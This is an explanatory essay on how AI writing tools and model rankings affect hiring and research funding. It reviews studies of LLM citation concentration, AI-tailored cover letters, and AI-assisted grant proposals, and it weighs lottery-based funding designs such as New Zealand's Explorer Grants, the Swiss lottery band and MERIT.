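*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement on choices that have no right answer. The researchers gave 11 models from three companies sets of 30 real papers on one machine-learning topic and let them cite at most ten. The models saw real titles and abstracts but false authors and dates, and no citation counts. Random choice would have given the most cited tenth of papers 15.6% of the citations, while the models gave them between 23% and 30%. The models also mostly favored the same papers. The correlation between two models' preferences averaged 0.63 to 0.70 for models from different companies and 0.77 to 0.83 for models from the same one.

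The models tended to favor papers on core methods over applied ones. Even the best possible mixture of models left about 55% of the excess concentration, so an applied researcher whose work one model leaves out can't expect to do much better with another.

Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices looked almost random. This shows that the models share a preference that these experts don't, but that preference may reflect something real that the experts missed. The human comparison is also weak because one expert did 41 of the 53 completed tasks.

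### What a tailored cover letter was worth

An unusual candidate can try to overcome a bad first impression by explaining herself in writing. According to a theory the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, a signal should persuade an employer if it is easier for able candidates to send than for weak ones, so that only the able find it worth sending. Writing a letter for one particular job used to take some effort, but it takes almost none with a language model.

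*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where workers send a short proposal and a price. A language model scored how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26 (the typical price was around $150).

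Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on an average application, but the longer they spent, the more tailored their proposals were, even among applications by the same worker. Workers who put in more effort were also more likely to complete the job successfully.

By 2024, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth $15, or $11 after accounting for use of the platform's own AI writing tool. These figures understate the fall because tailoring scores had become more spread out. Per point on the scoring scale, the value fell from about $9 to $3. Tailoring also no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job successfully.

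To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the job market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed written signals. In the model, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so employers hired them less often when they had little except price to judge by. Average wages fell by 5%.

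These figures are closer to a worst case than to a measurement of what happened, because tailoring has lost much, but not all, of its value. They also describe the top fifth of workers on jobs that pay up to $250, which is far from exceptional success. Employers' reduced ability to recognise good workers would matter more for a candidate with no track record, who has little else to show them.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found evidence of this on the same platform. After the platform introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023, the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 51%, while the correlation between past reviews and getting a reply rose by 5%. Cui and colleagues warn that relying more on reviews may favor established workers over newcomers. That would hurt untried workers like those Pallais hired. They found no evidence that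 overall hiring rates or wages changed, so any harm would come from a change in who got the work.

### Do AI-assisted proposals look more ordinary?

A scientist might want an unusual proposal to look familiar, since reviewers seem to mark down the most novel ones. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this at the NIH and the NSF. They studied about 5,700 confidential proposals from two universities, including rejected ones, and public records of about 131,000 grants. They used the wording of each summary to estimate how much of it a language model had written, and measured how far the summary's content was from what the same agency had funded the year before.

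The study compared each scientist's proposals with one another. The table shows the difference between low and high AI use (the 25th and 75th percentiles).

| Outcome | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 4 percentile points lower | About 5 percentile points lower |
| Chance of funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No clear difference |
| Papers from funded projects | About 5% more | No clear difference |
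| Papers in the most cited 5% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The change in distinctiveness is small and would move a project from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. But the change seems to involve more than wording, because when Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite summaries from 2021, before such tools were common, their measured distinctiveness barely changed.

That leaves two explanations. Language models may steer scientists toward ideas like those that have already won funding, or scientists may use them more for projects that were conventional to begin with. The title of Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* suggests a causal effect, but Qian and colleagues describe their results as correlations. To separate the two explanations, a university could have applicants register a one-paragraph description of their idea,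 offer AI help to a randomly chosen group of them, and then compare the final proposals with the descriptions.

The result for highly cited papers is also weak evidence that AI-assisted projects produce fewer breakthroughs per paper. The grants started in 2023 and 2024, and the citation data end in November 2025. Highly novel papers usually gather citations slowly at first, so most of their advantage would not be visible yet.

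If AI help does raise a proposal's chances at the NIH by making it resemble past winners, scientists with unusual ideas will have a reason to make them less unusual. This could happen even if reviewers don't use AI. Qian told Northwestern University that, as far as he knew, both agencies still relied on human reviewers.

### When AI help makes writing more informative

AI help doesn't necessarily make applications less useful to a selector. Their usefulness depends on the gap in writing scores between able and weak candidates, relative to how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to ability. In the table's starting case, able candidates average 6 points for their writing and weak ones average 4, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group.

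| Effect of AI | Able average | Weak average | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Adds 3 points for everyone | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Adds 3 points, but only half of each group uses it | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Adds 2 points for able candidates and 4 for weak ones | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Adds 4 points for able candidates and 2 for weak ones | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2.0 |
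| Removes differences unrelated to ability | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |

AI makes writing more informative in the last two rows. In the first of these, able candidates gain more from the tool, perhaps because they give it better material and catch its mistakes. In the last row, the tool removes differences that were misleading the selector. For example, a brilliant engineer who writes poor English might no longer score low because of her grammar.

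The evidence so far mostly fits the rows where AI makes writing less informative. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that the workers who had written the least tailored letters improved most, while the best writers gained 27% less. Only some applicants used the tool, and employers couldn't tell which. Cui and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Cowgill and colleagues on job applications and startup pitches. In that experiment, AI help made employers and investors less accurate at judging candidates, even though the employers knew which applicants had used it.

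Editing a letter drafted by the tool may still improve an applicant's chances. Most workers on Freelancer.com submitted the AI's letter with little or no change, but those who had written better letters before tended to spend longer editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Workers may edit more carefully when a job suits them, so this doesn't prove that the editing raised their chances.

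## How can a selection system keep places for outliers, and what does it cost?

A funder that fears losing the ecologist with the soil fungus could set aside a few places for proposals like hers. It would give up whatever the safer projects in those places would have achieved, which it can estimate in advance.

### The price of ten places

Suppose a funder has 100 places a year (the numbers here are invented). An ordinary place has a 30% chance of a success worth 1 and a 1% chance of an exceptional success worth 20. An exploratory place, which goes to an unusual proposal, has a 20% chance of the smaller success and a 3% chance of the exceptional one.

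| | Ordinary place | Exploratory place |
|---|---|---|
| Value from ordinary successes | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Value from exceptional successes | 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 | 0.03 × 20 = 0.60 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Making ten of the 100 places exploratory raises the expected total from 50 to 53. If the unusual proposals have a 1% chance of exceptional success, the total is 49, and if they have no chance, it is 47. The total stays at 50 if the chance is 1.5%. If the 3% figure is right, exploratory places raise the total whenever an exceptional success is worth more than five ordinary ones.

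The funder can't know the 3% rate in advance. Telling it reliably from 1% (80% power at the 5% significance level) takes about 760 cases in each group, or 76 rounds at ten exploratory places a round. Using all 90 ordinary places for comparison would shorten this to about 60 rounds. In the meantime, the exploratory places will produce no exceptional success in about three rounds out of four. Detecting the fall in the ordinary success rate, from 30% to 20%, takes only about 290 cases in each group. The funder will therefore see the loss from exploring long before the benefit, and will probably close the scheme if it judges it on the first few rounds.

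### Five designs

Reserving places is only one way to protect outliers.

| Design | What it needs | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved exploratory places | A separate budget and a test of what counts as exploratory | Cases that would lose to safer ones in open competition | Gatekeepers apply their usual tastes |
| Lottery among close scores | An estimate of how uncertain each score is | Cases near the cut-off | Cases that all reviewers scored low never reach the draw |
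| Small first awards | A cheap trial with an informative result | Cases whose promise shows only once work begins | Early results mislead, or no larger award follows |
| Human review of unfamiliar cases | A flag for unfamiliarity, and people who know what the model doesn't | Cases with important facts missing from the form | The people share the model's habits |
| Random admission of some rejects | Places for low-rated cases and long follow-up | Future applicants, by exposing mistakes | Too few cases to catch a rare success |

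### New Zealand's ballot

Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which are reserved for ideas that could transform a field and account for about 2% of its spending. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe the process in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Three assessors read each short application without knowing who wrote it and voted on whether the idea was potentially transformative and viable. Applications with at least two yes votes entered a draw.

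Between 2013 and 2019 the assessors rejected 308 of 394 applications before the draw. Of the 86 that remained, 56 won funding. In 2016 and 2018 every application that got past the assessors won, so no draw was needed. The assessors' opinions therefore decided far more cases than chance did, and the draw did not protect an idea that two of the three assessors found too strange.

The entry test can also become narrower. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) also require that applications be likely to advance Māori health. The scheme excludes basic research on biological mechanisms unless applicants show a pathway to better health, and the Council considers government priorities in its final decision. An early idea with no obvious use would have trouble qualifying.

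A ballot makes it possible to measure what a grant achieves, because winners and losers differ only by chance. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years. One of the team, Philip Clarke, told the Oxford health economics centre HERC that the results were inconclusive. Even a clear result would have shown only the effect of the funding, not whether a ballot picks better projects than a ranking.

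Austria's 1000 Ideas programme also reserves money for unconventional research and draws lots after review. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* reports that citations varied significantly more among the programme's projects than among projects funded by the same funder's conventional grants. Such schemes are meant to produce this wider variation, although it could come from more failures as well as more successes.

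### From scores to a lottery band

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries for proposals that its scores can't separate. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out the method:

1. Panel members score the proposals from 1 to 6. A statistical model treats each score as the proposal's true quality, plus an adjustment for how generous that member is, plus random error.
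2. The model generates many sets of true qualities that fit the scores, and ranks the proposals in each set. A proposal's average position is its expected rank. The middle half of its positions forms its 50% credible interval.
3. If the budget covers seven grants, the expected rank of the seventh-best proposal becomes the provisional funding line.
4. The funder accepts proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. It draws lots among the rest for the remaining grants.

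A proposal's expected rank also equals 1 plus the sum of each rival's chance of being better. If a proposal has two rivals, with a 40% and a 10% chance of being better, its expected rank is 1.5.

Heyard and colleagues tried the method on 79 fellowship applications that five panels had discussed in 2020. The medicine panel could fund seven of its 14 applications. The method accepted five, rejected five and left four to enter a random draw for the last two fellowships. The science and engineering panel also had four applications in a draw for two fellowships, and the other three panels needed no draw. In total, draws would have decided only four of the 32 fellowships.

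The lottery is this small partly because Heyard and colleagues used 50% intervals to limit the number of proposals in it, since lotteries are controversial. With normally distributed uncertainty, a 95% interval would be almost three times as wide. The number of proposals in real doubt may be large. In an Australian reanalysis cited by Wang, about 23% of applications won funding, but only 9% would have won no matter which reviewers assessed them.

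In a simulation where the true ranks were known, the recommended model's ranking had a mean squared error 14% lower than that of a ranking by simple averages, so some of the method's benefit doesn't depend on luck.

That model does little for outliers, however. It assumes the same error variance for every proposal, so disagreement among reviewers doesn't make a proposal's estimated score more uncertain. If every member gives the soil fungus proposal a 2, it won't enter the draw.

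### When does a funder need a lottery?

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that a funder doesn't need a lottery if it trusts its model's probabilities and cares only about expected results. A lottery's expected value is an average over the selections it could produce, so it can't be higher than the expected value of the best selection. The proof covers a single decision and leaves out anything the funder might learn for later rounds.

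Their case for lotteries assumes that the funder knows only a range for each proposal's quality. If two ranges overlap, either proposal could be the better one. Suppose two such proposals, A and B, compete for one grant. If the funder always picks A, then in the worst case B is better and the funder always gets the worse proposal. If it tosses a coin, it has an even chance of getting the better proposal, whichever that is.

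Goldberg and colleagues' algorithm, MERIT, extends this idea to thousands of proposals. It finds the selection probabilities that maximise the expected number of top proposals funded if the true ranking is the least favourable one that the ranges allow. It then adjusts the probabilities so that a proposal can never be funded while one whose whole range is higher is rejected.

Goldberg and colleagues compared MERIT with the Swiss rule and with a fixed ranking. On simulated data that fitted the Swiss model, all three found about the same share of the best proposals, as long as the ranking was corrected for reviewers' strictness. In the worst case, MERIT did better than the others on every dataset, beating the Swiss rule by up to 19 percentage points. But MERIT is designed for the worst case, and nobody knows how often reality comes close to it.

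On real Swiss grant data, similar shares of proposals went to a lottery under the two rules, 3.4% under MERIT and 3.7% under the Swiss rule. How the funder builds the ranges mattered much more. When Goldberg and colleagues used ranges that let each missing score take any possible value, the share was 27% under both rules.

A funder could therefore protect outliers by giving them wider ranges. Goldberg and colleagues suggest setting the width using experiments on reviewers' prejudices, including prejudice against highly original ideas. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale, so a funder using the same scale might raise the top of a very novel proposal's range by two or three points. Their experiment didn't show that the lower scores were wrong, though, so the right adjustment is uncertain.

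### Lotteries for a model's ranking

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, extend the case for lotteries to places allocated by a model. Their first argument comes from the philosopher John Broome. If several people have a claim to something they can't share, someone with a slightly weaker claim should have a slightly smaller chance of getting it, rather than no chance. Their second is that predictions are uncertain, and a fixed ranking commits the selector to the model's mistakes. When many selectors use similar models, the same people are rejected everywhere. In one simulation with more than two selectors, a lottery that lowered expected results by 2% cut the share of people rejected by every selector by more than 20%.

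Jain and colleagues used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland to measure how much accuracy is lost when some places are filled by lottery. They first used models to select the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed for at least a year, as if to offer them help. On average, 63.3% of those selected did stay unemployed that long. They then gave half the places to the top-ranked people and drew the rest from a pool around the cut-off with twice as many people as remaining places. This lowered the average by only 0.8 percentage points.

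They also tried two lotteries based on how uncertain each prediction was. For the first, they trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. If all 11 versions ranked someone in the top quarter, that person got a place. Everyone else's chance depended on how many versions ranked them there. With one type of model, 32% of the places were decided by lot, with a loss of 0.2 points.

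The second lottery flagged the 20% of people least like the training data and raffled among them the places that the model would have given to members of that group. With the same type of model, this affected only 1% of the places but lost 0.4 points, so the loss per place was far higher. The lottery changed which of the flagged people won places, not how many. A selector who wants to admit more outliers would need to reserve places for them in addition to holding the lottery.

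These costs concern average accuracy. The data include nothing like exceptional success, so they can't show whether a lottery finds more of it.

### Small first awards

A funder can try more unusual ideas if it starts each one with a small award. New Zealand's Explorer Grants, for example, provide up to NZ$150,000 before a researcher applies for larger funding elsewhere.

Suppose the funder in the example spends the money for its ten exploratory places in two stages. A first award costs a fifth of a full place, so 30 first awards cost as much as six places. The remaining money pays for five of the 30 projects to continue. Each project would still have a 3% chance of exceptional success if it ran to the end.

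| How the funder chooses the five | Expected exceptional successes |
|---|---|
| No first stage (ten full projects) | 0.30 |
| At random | 0.15 |
| By early results with a correlation of 0.5 with final quality | 0.52 |

Staging therefore works well if early results are informative and wastes money if they aren't. It breaks even at a correlation of about 0.24. Early citations would be a poor guide to novel work, so after a year it would be better to ask the ecologist whether the compound reduces seizures in mice.

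The second stage also needs its own money. If the ecologist has to take good early results to an ordinary panel that dislikes novelty, the first award may only delay her rejection.

### Which cases should people see?

Human reviewers can help most with cases unlike most of the model's training data, and these don't always have low scores. In the Swiss unemployment data, Jain and colleagues found unusual people for whom all 11 versions of a model made the same confident prediction and were wrong. A selector should therefore send reviewers cases that are unlike the training data, as well as cases on which versions of the model disagree.

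The choice of experts matters too, because those who judge proposals much as the model does, as la Caixa's probably did, will miss the same cases. A funder could send the soil-fungus proposal to a fungal chemist from outside its usual pool and, rather than request an overall score, ask whether the compound could reach the brain. A phone call may be the most useful step for the scientist with the four-year gap in her CV.

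### Admitting some rejects at random

Admitting some rejected applicants at random can reveal mistakes that the model and the reviewers share. The US Army Air Forces' 1943 experiment in pilot selection was similar.

If none of 60 randomly admitted rejects succeeds, the true success rate among rejects is probably below 5%. But if 0.5% of rejects would have had an exceptional success, a selector with five audit places a year would wait 40 years on average to find one. Audits are therefore more useful for checking whether the cut-off is roughly right than for finding exceptional people among the rejects.

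A selector can learn more about outliers by giving unusual rejects a higher chance of admission, as long as it records each reject's chance. If unusual rejects have a 2% chance and other rejects have a 0.5% chance, each unusual reject admitted counts as 50 people in the final estimate, and each other reject admitted counts as 200.

### What should a selector measure?

Most selectors can set aside only a few audit places, but they can follow rejected applicants who find a place elsewhere. The most direct measure is the share of applicants with exceptional later success whom the selector had rejected. Suppose a funder accepts 10% of its applicants, and 40 past applicants later achieve something exceptional.

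| Type of applicant | Exceptional successes | Rejected by the funder | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Others | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| All | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The funder rejected 70% of the future stars, fewer than the 90% a lottery would have rejected. The gap between the first two rows is more worrying, because the funder did no better with unusual applicants than a lottery would have. With only ten such cases, this could be chance.

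The count also leaves out people who would have succeeded with the grant but failed without it. Evaluators should use the same sources to follow everyone for the same number of years, and should report how many people they couldn't trace.

A selector that uses a model should also report the model's accuracy on rare types separately. If a model is right about 90% of common cases but only 50% of rare ones, and rare cases make up 2% of the total, its overall accuracy is 89.2%, only 0.8 percentage points below its accuracy on common cases. The selector should also check whether the model's errors on rare types are mostly underestimates or overestimates, since only underestimates keep good outliers out.

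### Is this unfair to candidates with higher scores?

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that a weighted lottery could give a medicine to someone who barely needs it while another person dies. Jain and colleagues accept a version of this objection and suggest leaving very strong and very weak claims out of the draw.

The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research in the UK, draws lots among all applications above a quality threshold. About 60% of applicants pass, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Goldberg and colleagues criticise this kind of rule because a clearly better proposal can lose to a clearly worse one. The Swiss rule and MERIT draw from a narrower group, but both can also have odd effects. On Swiss data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some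 proposals' chances under the Swiss rule from 75% to 52%, because the larger budget moved the funding line into a more crowded part of the ranking.

Applicants seem to accept lotteries for small, risky schemes more readily than for other grants. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 40% for other types of grant. Several respondents wanted outstanding proposals funded first and lots drawn for the rest. Among past winners, 78% accepted the Explorer lottery, compared with 44% of applicants whom the assessors had turned down. Only 39% of those invited replied to the survey.

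### Can applicants fake being unusual?

Reserving places for unusual proposals gives every applicant a reason to look unusual, which is another example of Goodhart's law, and a language model can make a routine proposal sound strange in seconds. Facts that a funder can check, such as an applicant's work history or whether anyone has tried the method before, are harder to fake than an original tone. If the selector fills audit places at random from all rejects, faking unusualness doesn't improve anyone's chances of getting one.

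Lotteries can also attract more applications. The British Academy received about 600 in a round before it introduced its lottery and more than 1,100 in the latest round it reported. Some of the new applicants may be people whom the old system discouraged, but assessors still have to read every application. Three quarters of the New Zealand applicants said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent preparing. New Zealand limits each lead researcher to one application, which stops them from improving their chances by submitting several.

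### What if reviewers dislike novelty too?

A design that requires reviewers' approval can lose some of the cases it is meant to protect, as New Zealand's panels may have done. A funder can instead ask reviewers to exclude only proposals that are impossible or unsafe, and choose among the rest by lottery. This protects more strange ideas but also lets in more bad ones. In Wang's test, a lottery among all rejected papers did clearly worse on citations than choosing those with the highest average scores. Golden tickets require only one supporter, and exploration bonuses don't require any human approval.

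### Where failure harms other people

The budget example assumed that a failed project is worth nothing. If an exploratory place also had a 1% chance of causing harm worth −30, its expected value would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, which would erase its advantage. A medical school that admits an unusual applicant can limit this risk, because students have years of supervised training before they treat patients alone. A hospital that appoints an unusual surgeon can't rely on that, so it should test her in a simulator or under supervision first. Jain and colleagues also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, because a court must judge each defendant's case separately, and defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals.
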